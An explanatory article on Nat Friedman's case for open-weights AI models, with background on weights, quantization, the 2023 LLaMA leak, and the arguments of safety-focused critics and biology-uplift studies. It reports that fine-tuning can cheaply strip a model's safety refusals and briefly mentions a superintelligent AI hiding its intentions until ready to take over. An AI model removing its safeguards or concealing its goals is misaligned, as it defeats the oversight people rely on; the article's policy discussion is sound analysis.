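# Nat Friedman's case for open-source and open-weights AI models

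## Who Nat Friedman is and what releasing a model's weights means

Nat Friedman (born 1977) is an American software executive and investor who heads product at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division where Meta develops its AI models. He spent most of his career in or near open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. From 2018 to 2021 he was chief executive of GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share code. In 2023 he argued, briefly and with reservations, that it is probably better if more people can run and modify AI models.

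That view is part of a wider dispute over whether AI developers should publish their models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that publishes them gives up control over who uses the model and for what, and has no practical way to regain it.

### From GNOME to Meta

Friedman came to open source as a student. In 1996, as a freshman at MIT, he befriended the programmer Miguel de Icaza on a chat network that Friedman had set up for people interested in Linux, the free operating system. De Icaza later started GNOME, a free desktop for Linux, and in 1999 the two founded a company, later called Ximian, to write applications for GNOME. Friedman also chaired the GNOME Foundation. Novell, a business-software company, bought Ximian in 2003, and Friedman became its chief technology and strategy officer for open source,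 a post he held until January 2010. During those years Novell released parts of its NetMail server as open source and began moving 6,000 of its employees off Microsoft Windows and Office.

His next company, Xamarin, which he and de Icaza founded in 2011, built on Mono, a free reimplementation of Microsoft's .NET programming platform, and sold developers a proprietary toolkit for phone apps. Microsoft bought Xamarin in 2016. Two years later it agreed to pay $7.5 billion for GitHub and made Friedman chief executive. GitHub hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, though the platform itself is proprietary. Under Friedman it started GitHub Sponsors, through which users pay open-source developers, and in 2021 it launched GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot ran on closed OpenAI models, which its users could not download. Friedman has no record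 of objecting to closed models on principle, and he shipped one of the first that programmers used widely.

He announced in November 2021 that he was leaving GitHub, and turned to investing in AI companies with the entrepreneur Daniel Gross. The pair also put up prize money in 2023 for the Vesuvius Challenge, a public contest to read carbonised Roman scrolls from X-ray scans. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why Friedman had not given a grant to the researchers already working on the scrolls. Friedman answered that the problem had many possible solutions and that a contest would get many people trying them: "Many eyes may make it shallow as a task." The phrase adapts an old open-source maxim that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow.

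Friedman joined Meta in June 2025, and accounts of his rank there differ. *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, an organisation chart by Mann and Huang last updated in January 2026, names him co-leader of that division with Alexandr Wang, former head of the data company Scale AI. But Fortune (2025) had already reported in August 2025 that, under a reorganisation, Friedman leads product and applied research and reports to Wang. "Co-leader" probably dates from the division's launch. Later reports fit the narrower role. Сизов (2026), in *Мета визнає, що схожість Muse та OpenClaw не є випадковістю*, calls him head of product. In an interview that appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *首次专访Muse负责人* (2026), Mona Sarantakos, the product lead for Meta's personal agent Muse, described Friedman as deeply involved in Muse throughout and Wang as the person responsible for models.

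Early in 2026 Friedman urged Sarantakos to try OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and that trial led to Muse. Friedman later wrote on X, as Сизов reported, that OpenClaw had strongly inspired Muse but that Meta had built Muse from scratch. None of this means that he decides whether Meta publishes a model's weights, and the company's choices are not reliable evidence of his opinion.

### Weights, and three degrees of openness

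A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with its weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program that does this is fairly short, and much of it is public knowledge. Most of what a model can do depends on its weights, which developers set by training the model. In training, a computer predicts the next fragment across an enormous body of text and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions more accurate.

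Training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing, but the result is a file that can be copied with almost none. The file's size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. LLaMA, the language model that Meta introduced in February 2023, came in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the smallest version takes up about 14 gigabytes and the largest about 130. Quantization, or storing each weight with fewer bits, shrinks the file but causes some loss of quality. At four bits per weight, the smallest LLaMA needs about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

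What a developer hands over determines what other people can do:

| | Closed model | Open-weights model | Open-source AI, in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders receive | Access through the developer's product or programming interface | The weights | The weights, the code and the data information needed to rebuild the model |
| Running it privately | No | Yes, given the hardware | Yes, given the hardware |
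| Further training | Only if the developer offers it as a service | Yes | Yes |
| Studying how the developer made it | Only from what the developer chooses to publish | Only from what the developer chooses to publish | Yes |

The strict sense comes from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. In October 2024 it published a separate definition for AI. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require every developer to publish all the data, since some may be private or illegal to share.

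Well-known releases rarely go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the Initiative asks for. (Beside this finding, Mozilla prints the ten criteria of the older software definition, which don't cover training data. The data requirement comes from the 2024 definition.) Fully open models do exist. Mozilla cites one that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. Some existed in 2023 too, including the RedPajama models, the largest of which had only 7 billion weights.

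A model's licence can also keep it from qualifying as open source. When Meta made Llama 2 openly downloadable in July 2023, its terms required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and prohibited certain uses. The Initiative's older software definition forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, so Llama 2 would have failed it even if Meta had published all the training data.

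People ignore most of this in everyday talk. Mozilla itself uses "open" for any model with downloadable weights unless it specifies otherwise. Patel titled one part of his March 2023 interview with Friedman "Open Source in AI", a year and a half before the Initiative released its AI definition. In arguments from that period, "open source" usually means open weights, and the practical question is whether people outside the company can obtain the model and change it.

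### What carries over from software

People who object to the loose usage often compare weights to a compiled program, the machine-readable version of software that a company ships while keeping the source code to itself. The comparison holds for rebuilding, since nobody can reconstruct Llama from its weights, but it works less well for modification. Changing a compiled program without the source is slow and frustrating, whereas people routinely change a model with only its weights and a set of new examples, by training it further in a process called fine-tuning. Someone who wants a model that writes better legal Italian doesn't need the trillions of words used in the original training. Researchers have more reason to want that data, because it lets them check whether a benchmark's questions had leaked into it, or how much of an impressive answer repeats a passage the model has seen.

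So an open-weights model has much of what programmers value in open-source software. They can copy it, adapt it, and run it on their own machines without sending their data to anyone. The developer cannot withdraw it or raise its price. People can also use it where no company would bother to offer a service. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

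Running a model privately costs more than running most software, however. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines a range of benchmarks, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores twenty-three points below. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named any other. The survey also found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames more on the tooling than on the models.

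Permission to run a model is therefore most useful to people with equipment and skill. Open-source software had the same weakness, according to Kelkar (2026) in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*. The open-source movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers, and Kelkar thinks advocates of open weights now have to decide whom they want to free. Friedman's career has centered on developers. His companies made tools for programmers, and GitHub's customers were programmers. The people who gain from "more people can modify it" may be far fewer than the people who use AI, although users can still benefit indirectly from what developers build.

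The many-eyes maxim applies poorly to model weights. In an open-source program, a reader who notices a fault can find the line responsible and propose a correction, which other people can check line by line before the maintainers adopt it. A weights file holds billions of unlabelled numbers, and a fault such as getting a medical fact wrong or complying with requests to help with fraud is usually spread across many of them. A user can fine-tune the model until the fault seems to go away, but then has to test for whatever else the training changed. Two people's improvements to a model also combine less dependably than two patches to a program.

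Outsiders can still examine an open-weights model more thoroughly than a closed one. They can run as many tests as they can afford, without asking permission, and record the model's internal activity while it works. This helps research, but it is a different benefit from the one that made open-source software easier to repair. Anyone who argues from the software precedent needs to specify which benefit they mean.

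Letting people modify a model also carries a risk that ordinary software mostly lacks. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals depend on the weights, so anyone who can fine-tune a model to write better Italian can also fine-tune it to stop refusing. If the developer later publishes a safer version, people can keep using the old one.

### The LLaMA leak

These questions had little practical importance until early 2023, because the strongest language models were closed. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA and offered its weights, for non-commercial use, to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

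Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, reported on 8 March that anyone could now download, alter and use as they wished a model that Meta had reserved for approved researchers and government organisations. Guzman cited Vice's description of the leak as the first of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta said it would keep sharing its research models despite the leak.

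The two camps Guzman describes have not changed much since. Supporters of openness wanted people beyond a developer and its partners to be able to test a model for biases and flaws, and some hoped the leak would push companies to build better safeguards. Critics replied that giving testers open access to a model also gives access to people with bad intentions. Most large developers kept their models closed.

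Meta's screening had lasted about a week, which shows how hard it is to share weights with only a chosen group. One careless or defiant recipient can undo the restriction, and approving more researchers means trusting more of them. One could conclude that developers should keep powerful models to themselves, or that they may as well publish them openly and let honest users have what determined ones will get anyway. Meta moved towards open publication with Llama 2 that July. Patel interviewed Friedman in the same month as the leak, when people outside the large companies were only beginning to find out what they could do with such a model.

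Since then, Friedman has taken part in the dispute through a few interviews, some posts on X and acts of support, including investments. He does not appear to have written a long essay on the subject. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued for open models at much greater length, and Gross has often spoken alongside Friedman, but their arguments are evidence of Friedman's views only where Friedman has made them himself.

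## Friedman's case for letting more people use and modify models

Friedman's main statement on open models is a single answer in his March 2023 interview with Patel, who asked whether someone with a lifetime in open source was happy with the way AI had turned out. Friedman said he didn't know and that his opinion had been changing. He was increasingly worried about safety, specifically about something like an industrial accident or misuse. These risks didn't trouble him much in the short term. He could imagine things going badly in the long term, but said "I don't know what to do about them". Even so, he thought the world was probably better off with more people tinkering with and using these models, "at least in their current state".

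That last phrase ties the claim to a date. The model he went on to praise was roughly as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. In April 2026, in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, he described models that could search code all night and find decades-old bugs in the Linux kernel. He didn't say there whether his earlier view extends to such models. One of the hosts included open-source models in a choice of topics, but Gross chose to talk about how data centres look, and Friedman didn't return to the subject.

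Friedman's reasons in 2023 were practical. Patel also asked him about Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, who holds that users have a moral right to study and change the programs they run. Friedman agreed that freedom is very valuable in some places, but he thought most people want a computer that works and don't want to configure a sound driver. Because his case rests on what people get out of openness, nothing he told Patel would oblige him to keep defending wide access to models if it began to do more harm than good.

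### LLaMA on a laptop

Friedman's example was from the previous weekend, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov got LLaMA, whose weights had just leaked, to run on a MacBook. Friedman did the same on his own laptop and found the model fun to play with.

In *Become a sponsor to Georgi Gerganov*, Gerganov describes starting a small software library in September 2022 to solve some problems at work and practise the C programming language, then trying it on new models for fun. In the first notes to the LLaMA version, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, Gerganov admitted hacking it together in an evening and having no idea whether it worked correctly.

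Quantization made the model fit. A program divides the weights into small blocks of, say, 32 and stores one scale for each block. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values, so with a scale of 0.1 they cover the range from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. The program rounds a weight of 0.234 to 0.2 and stores only the number 2. Rounding changes a weight within that range by at most half a step, or 0.05. These errors partly cancel out across billions of weights, and the model still works, though somewhat less well.

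At four bits per weight, the smallest LLaMA needs 3.5 gigabytes. The scales, one 16-bit number for every 32 weights, add half a bit per weight, which brings the file to about 3.9 gigabytes. The program also needs some memory for the text it is working on. A smaller file makes the model faster as well, because the laptop has to read every weight from memory for each fragment of text it produces. Apple's M2 chip reads about 100 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most seven fragments a second from the original 14-gigabyte file, if that file fits in memory at all, and at most about 25 from the smaller one.

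Friedman called the result "almost GPT-3 quality". That was a fair, even modest, description of the LLaMA version with 13 billion weights. Meta reported that this version beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks. But Friedman didn't say which size he was running, and Willison began with the 7-billion version before moving to the 13-billion one the next morning. Meta didn't claim that the 7-billion version beat GPT-3, and its tests used models whose weights had not been rounded.

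Benchmarks also made LLaMA look more useful than it was. Meta had trained it to continue a text, and it often failed to follow instructions. Friedman compared models at this stage to unrefined oil. People hadn't known how good GPT-3 was, he said, until OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and released it as ChatGPT. Anyone who wanted a helpful assistant out of LLaMA still had to train it to follow instructions, which required the weights.

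Friedman's example is strongest as a case for letting people experiment. Someone with the model file on a laptop loses only an evening if an idea fails. They can run the same question ten thousand times under different settings, remove a layer to see what breaks, or try storing the weights in three bits instead of four. Gerganov's program was itself such an experiment, and he didn't need anyone at Meta to agree that a laptop version was worth making.

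Changing a model's weights takes more memory than running the model. Fine-tuning a whole model the usual way needs around 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 112 gigabytes for the smallest LLaMA, because the computer must also track how it is adjusting each weight. Other methods use less memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. Friedman's word "tinker" can cover both running and changing a model, but on his laptop he had only run one.

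### What tinkerers find

Friedman returned to tinkerers later in the interview, arguing that nobody really knows what a model can do until people try it. He described a progression "from hardware to researchers to tinkerers to products" and thought many capabilities were still confined to the labs.

Friedman believed that OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to grow as it did, and Patel confirmed that OpenAI's press office had described the coming release to him as minor. Friedman had used GPT-4 before its release and still couldn't say what it would be worth, because its new abilities were hard to discover. Only the night before his conversation with Patel, someone had told him that it was far better than GPT-3 at Korean and Japanese.

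He had learned the same lesson from building GitHub Copilot. His team first built a chatbot that answered programmers' questions, but only about a quarter of its answers were any good. They then had the model offer three versions of a whole block of code, but users had to read them all and often found none worth keeping. After four or five months, the team found a design that worked, in which grey text appeared as the programmer typed, completing a single line in the middle of a block of code and a whole block at the start of one. The first users were all GitHub's own engineers, and more than 60% of them were still using the tool after thirty days.

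Copilot shows the value of experimenting, though the experimenters used a closed model through a partnership with OpenAI. Friedman's own hobby projects often haven't needed access to a model's weights either. In early 2026 he connected the agent OpenClaw to the cameras in his house and told it to make sure he drank enough water. It told him to go to the kitchen, then sent him a picture of himself drinking. OpenClaw is open source, but he ran it on Anthropic's Opus, a closed model.

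Another of his projects shows how a closed model can limit someone who wants to improve it. In Thompson's *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman About Apple and AI* (2024), published in the business newsletter Stratechery, Friedman recalled building a bot that used GPT-3 to browse the web. When he later switched it to GPT-4, he expected a large improvement but got a small one. He concluded that the training data contained too few examples of browsing. With access only through OpenAI's interface, he could do little to fix this. Someone with the weights could have collected examples and trained the model on them. Friedman did not make this point himself, but it supports his view better than the laptop example does.

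Friedman also believes more broadly that the world is much less efficient than it looks, which favours having many people try things. He told Patel that when he sees a good idea, he doesn't assume someone must already be working on it. In 2024 he described the AI industry as carrying out a distributed search for things that work, and said he was shocked at how little it had found. Even failures could contribute to such a search. The online grocer Webvan went bankrupt, but some people who had worked on its warehouses founded the robotics company that Amazon later bought to automate its own warehouses.

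The more people experiment with a model, the more likely it is that someone will find a particular good use for it. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a hundred people working independently have about a 10% chance that at least one of them finds it, and five thousand have more than a 99% chance. But their attempts may not be independent. Friedman himself told Patel that most people copy their ideas from others, that the internet has made this worse, and that competing models were all pretty similar. Five thousand people who read the same posts may have the same chance as a few hundred working independently. The calculation also applies to harmful uses, which is where safety-focused critics begin.

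Friedman also wanted tinkerers to work on safety. He thought AI carried a small chance of really bad outcomes and that any solutions were likely to be technical, perhaps a piece of code with instructions for using it. He was perplexed that there was no open-source community for alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He said some alignment researchers believed they shouldn't release their work, so for a while there would be plenty of open work on capabilities but none on safety. That was partly why he had invested in people working on alignment. This part of his case doesn't require publishing a leading model's weights, since researchers can share safety tools while keeping the models closed.

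### Whether AI would spread anyway

Patel also asked whether AI would end up concentrated in a few companies. Friedman thought the forces spreading it widely were somewhat stronger. Models needed data and graphics chips, and he called both commodities. The internet had supplied the data, and video games had paid for the chips. Some owners of data were starting to block automated collection, but he considered that marginal. He said the best training methods would fit on a couple of sheets of paper. Chips were getting more efficient, and the largest training runs used perhaps 10,000 of the millions in existence. The only force he saw favoring concentration was the cost of training, and he wasn't convinced that a trillion-dollar model would be worth much more than a hundred-billion-dollar one.

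Friedman also expected the labs' secrets to leak, though he knew they were valuable. A new technique that halves the cost of a $100 million training run is worth $50 million. He had asked traders at a successful hedge fund what would happen if their best trader spent ten minutes a month publicly explaining the fund's month-old strategies. They told him that profits would be down by about 80% after a year, and that the strategies would have to be ten years old for the disclosures to do little damage.

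The hedge-fund story shows how valuable a secret can be, but it also weakens any claim that secrets generally leak quickly, since the fund had evidently kept its own. Friedman expected AI labs to keep secrets less well, for reasons specific to them. Their secrets were simple. Their researchers came from universities, where people publish, and many of them lived together or socialised with people from other labs. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so a researcher can leave one lab and join a rival. Friedman mentioned one who had trained leading models at both DeepMind and OpenAI and had just gone to work for Elon Musk. The labs were already publishing much less, but he thought they were still far from the secrecy of a hedge fund or the Manhattan Project, and that their discoveries would have "a relatively short half-life".

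These were forecasts, and Friedman did not offer them as reasons to publish anything. Others might be tempted to: if everyone will soon have the technology, a developer gains little by holding back. Suppose that outsiders will have an equivalent model in *T* months whatever the developer does. Publishing now gives them those months early. If early access does an amount of good *B* and an amount of harm *H* each month, the release is worth

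*T* × (*B* − *H*).

Faster spread makes *T* smaller, which shrinks the good and the harm in the same proportion. This lowers the stakes of the developer's decision but doesn't help the developer make it. The formula also leaves out what people might do during a delay, such as repairing software before attackers get the model, and that omission favours release.

A leaked secret is also worth less to an outsider than a set of already trained weights, because someone who learns the $50 million technique still has to pay for the rest of the training run.

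Friedman's later remarks suggest that *T* is longer than he expected in 2023. In June 2024 he told Thompson that OpenAI had been willing to spend a billion dollars a year on high-quality labelled data, and that other labs were buying it too. In April 2026 he said at the Stripe event that teaching models new fields was hard work, because good people had to construct the data and the practice tasks. He also advised the audience to buy next year's computer now, since prices would probably rise. He did not withdraw his forecast of wide spread on either occasion. But data that costs a billion dollars a year is not a commodity. If outsiders can't assemble a good model from cheap ingredients, they depend on some rich developer choosing to publish one, and a release then has larger effects, both good and bad.

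### Competition and defence

Friedman's remarks on competition did not depend on open weights either. In the 2024 interview he counted between three and five companies at about the same level, naming Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, X and Meta. He expected prices to keep falling by 90% a year, so that a dollar's worth of AI would cost a cent in two years, and he thought no company would have the power to keep prices up. That was good news for anyone building applications. He noted that most of these companies planned to sell access through programming interfaces, and competition between closed models would be enough to drive prices down. Open weights could strengthen that competition by letting any hosting company offer the same model, but he did not make that argument.

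In that interview, Gross argued more boldly than Friedman for models on people's own devices, saying he couldn't see why they shouldn't become really good. Friedman agreed that they would improve dramatically, but pointed out that just keeping a model with three billion weights in a phone's memory uses a significant amount of energy.

The title of Friedman's first Stratechery interview with Gross, in October 2022, refers to "the Democratization of AI", and Stratechery's list of their interviews, *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross*, summarises it as being about the decentralization of AI. Both phrases are Stratechery's wording, not quotations from Friedman.

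Friedman's 2026 remarks on security are closer to an argument for wide access. At the Stripe event, he said open-source programmers had believed that many readers would make a program secure, yet AI models had just found bugs that those readers had missed for decades. He expected defenders to win eventually, because a company can refuse to release software until its models stop finding faults in it, but he thought a great deal of software would be hacked in the meantime. He was thinking of companies that can afford to run such checks constantly. He did not discuss it, but cheap open-weights models could also let volunteers who maintain small open-source projects run these checks, though attackers could use the same models.

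### Grants, tools and investments

Friedman has spent money on getting more people to work with AI, but only some of it has gone to open models. In 2022 he and Gross started AI Grant, which gave new projects money and credits for Microsoft's cloud. According to Thompson, all three of them felt there wasn't nearly enough activity around AI. The programme was a call for products, which could run on closed models. The following year Friedman built nat.dev, a website where people could use popular language models. It let more people try the models but didn't give them the weights.

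Friedman's clearest act in support of open weights was to back Gerganov, who founded ggml.ai in 2023 to develop the library behind the laptop version of LLaMA. Friedman and Gross provided the company's first funding, according to its page, *GGML*. The library is free for anyone to use, change and sell, and its developers designed it for ordinary hardware. The AI newsletter Latent Space reported at the time that people converted Llama 2 to Gerganov's format immediately after Meta released it in July 2023. When Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, bought the company in 2026, Willison wrote that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's effect on models that people run on their own machines. The library went from a hobby project to a widely used tool in three years, which makes it a strong example for Friedman of what tinkerers contribute.

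Friedman does not appear to have endorsed Meta's campaign for Llama 2. Neither he nor Gross is among the many signatories from business and universities on Meta's (2023) statement of support for its open approach. The signatories include Alexandr Wang, who now runs the division where Friedman works, and Chris Wanstrath, Friedman's predecessor as head of GitHub.

Friedman had a financial interest in much of this. Thompson warned readers that Friedman and Gross might own shares in companies they discussed, and Gross said in 2026 that the two had invested in more than a hundred startups. Startups that build on other companies' models, and their investors, gain when models are cheap and plentiful. This interest is less of a reason to discount what Friedman told Patel about LLaMA, because Gerganov had no company to invest in at the time.

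## Safety-focused critics and where Friedman agrees with them

Friedman told Patel in 2023 that he was increasingly worried about accidents and misuse, so he shares some of the fears of open-weights critics. The critics disagree with one another. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, worries that a company will one day publish weights that are too dangerous to release and can't be taken back. The blogger Scott Alexander sees real dangers but wouldn't campaign for a ban. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, supports open models that lack dangerous abilities and wants governments to require safety tests.

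None of these critics was responding to Friedman. Mowshowitz made his fullest case in a reply to Zuckerberg, and Alexander and Anthropic were writing about a dispute in the summer of 2026 over whether the United States should restrict open models.

### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model can watch for criminal use, cut off the users responsible, repair safeguards that someone has bypassed, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored on private machines. For models with dangerous capabilities, AISI calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".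 AISI also thinks open weights have benefits, and some of its own safety research depends on them.

Suppose a developer discovers, two months after releasing a model, that criminals are using it. If the model is closed, the developer can block that use and end the harm. If it is open, criminals can keep using it until a better tool replaces it, perhaps two years after the release, so the same mistake does harm for twelve times as long. A developer might reasonably accept a small chance of such a mistake with a closed model but not with an open one.

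Mowshowitz's *Llama Llama-3-405B* (2024) discusses Meta's Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. It quotes Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade, which had found that someone could strip the safety training from a smaller Llama model in minutes for fifty cents. Ladish noted that OpenAI was also about to let customers fine-tune one of its closed models, but that OpenAI, unlike Meta, could shut down an obviously malicious version.

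Mowshowitz thinks this changes what counts as a safety test. Meta had reported that Llama 3.1 gave people no significant help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. He would give that result weight only if the testers had used a version without safeguards, because criminals will have that version. Even then, he would give it only partial weight, because users can make a model more capable with additional tools and training after its release.

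A developer could instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Anthropic has worked with AE Studio on training methods that might allow this, and calls the methods promising. In *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Mowshowitz doubted that the knowledge would stay out once someone fine-tuned the model, or that every company would agree to publish a weaker product. The host, Nathan Labenz, replied that the companies might not get to choose, because the Chinese government already reviews models before release and has delayed some.

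Mowshowitz also rejects Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux. People who run Linux want it to be secure, and a fix that protects one user protects the rest. Failures mostly hurt the people running the software, and programmers have time to fix them. But someone who runs an AI model may want it to hurt other people, or may accept a risk to them in exchange for a better result. Even if many people study the model, they cannot correct the copy a criminal is using.

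Zuckerberg argued that keeping weights private was futile because China would steal them. Friedman's forecast that the labs' secrets would leak was instead about training techniques, which a researcher can remember and take to a new job. Mowshowitz quotes the policy researcher Lennart Heim, who thinks weights are easier to protect because they take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a company has a better chance of preventing or noticing a theft. A government that steals a model also has reason to keep it secret, whereas a public release gives it to everyone.

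Mowshowitz concedes that closed models don't solve the problem. Concentrating powerful AI puts some group of people in charge of it, which he finds terrifying too. But if everyone has it, he expects competition to push people into handing more and more decisions to AI, with nobody able to slow the process.

### The case against seeking a ban now

Alexander accepts much of this. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he predicts that open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run. But he agrees with their defenders that only an open model can truly belong to its user. People who depend on a company's model have to follow the company's rules, which matters more if AI becomes central to the economy.

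He argues against seeking a ban because governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly after a small one. People worried about AI should therefore, he says, focus their limited influence on dangers where the first warning would come too late. He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that group, since such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He leaves out criminal hacking, which might cause billions of dollars in damage, because he expects the government to step in long before the internet collapses.

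Bioterrorism is the harder case. Alexander points out that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He reasons that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an AI-assisted attack that killed two people would be enough to cause a ban.

Alexander himself raises the best objection to this, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempt while AI is only slightly helpful to attackers. If attempts came at random about once every two years, and models took a year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand, there would be a 60% chance of no attempt in that year. But he expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and thinks hacking alone would probably get the government's attention.

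Mowshowitz is less confident that there will be a warning. On the podcast he said that hackers would start with easy targets and move on to harder ones, but that biology was closer to all or nothing, because a pathogen either can sustain a pandemic or can't. He put the chance of a serious biological incident in the following twelve months at roughly 5%.

People who had already downloaded the model behind the first incident would also keep their copies after a ban. The ban could still stop companies from hosting that model and prevent the release of stronger ones. Alexander's plan works best if the model behind the first attack is only a little dangerous and the very dangerous ones haven't come out yet.

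Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position in a statement in July 2026. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks open models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, for much the same reasons AISI does. But in his view, forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, as some officials were reportedly considering, would not stop criminals from using them. He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking and biological dangers and for signs that the model doesn't do what people intend.

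Anthropic would gain from rules that held back its open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn that closer scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Even a rule that applied equally to everyone could favour closed models if the tests gave credit for monitoring, which the developer of an open model can't promise. Anthropic's support may also not last. Alexander calls the statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

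### How capable is too capable

Friedman's approval in March 2023 covered models as they were then, and no threshold of his is known.

Sixteen months later, Mowshowitz gave a similar verdict on Llama 3.1, a much stronger model. He thought it was more than 99% likely to be safe enough, and that releasing it was good for the world, leaving aside America's lead over its rivals. He based this on what people already knew about models in GPT-4's class, since he didn't think Meta's tests would have caught a serious problem. But if Meta kept releasing ever more capable models, he expected one of them eventually to be capable of a catastrophe, and he saw a very good chance that tests like Meta's would miss it.

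A threshold is hard to set partly because a model's danger depends on how well its potential targets are defended. A model that can break into most hospitals' systems is dangerous to publish this year, but much less so in two years if the hospitals have repaired those systems by then. Alexander and AISI both care about how far open models trail closed ones because the lag gives defenders some months to prepare. A fixed limit on a model's abilities would ignore that preparation, but a limit that took it into account would require someone to judge, before each release, how well the defenders had prepared.

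### Whether a release adds risk

A model release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A dangerous-sounding answer from a model matters less if people can find the same answer with a search engine.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory experiment on this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants any techniques, and they had to work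 out which materials they needed.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

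The experiment makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

It also tested closed models from mid-2025, which ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Models have improved a great deal since. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA.

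AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. AI may therefore be most useful to someone who already has the laboratory skills but lacks the knowledge, though neither experiment tested such people.

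Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides more direct evidence on open weights. The company released Beam, its first open model, in November 2026. The report compares thirteen open models on a test of laboratory problems involving dangerous human pathogens. They scored between 48% and 61%, and a score of 31% is already better than the median expert's. On a separate set of 398 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused about 65%, but ten of the other models refused fewer than 36%. Someone seeking dangerous help from most of these models often wouldn't need to remove any safeguards.

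Reflection AI also asked twenty people without scientific training to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model. They had five hours and no other sources. An expert graded the plans and gave zero to nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

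The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show how much AI helped. Ten people are also too few to reveal rare successes. If 5% of novices could write a good plan with a model's help, there would still be about a 60% chance that all ten would fail. The critics fear rare successes most, since an open release reaches everyone who might try.

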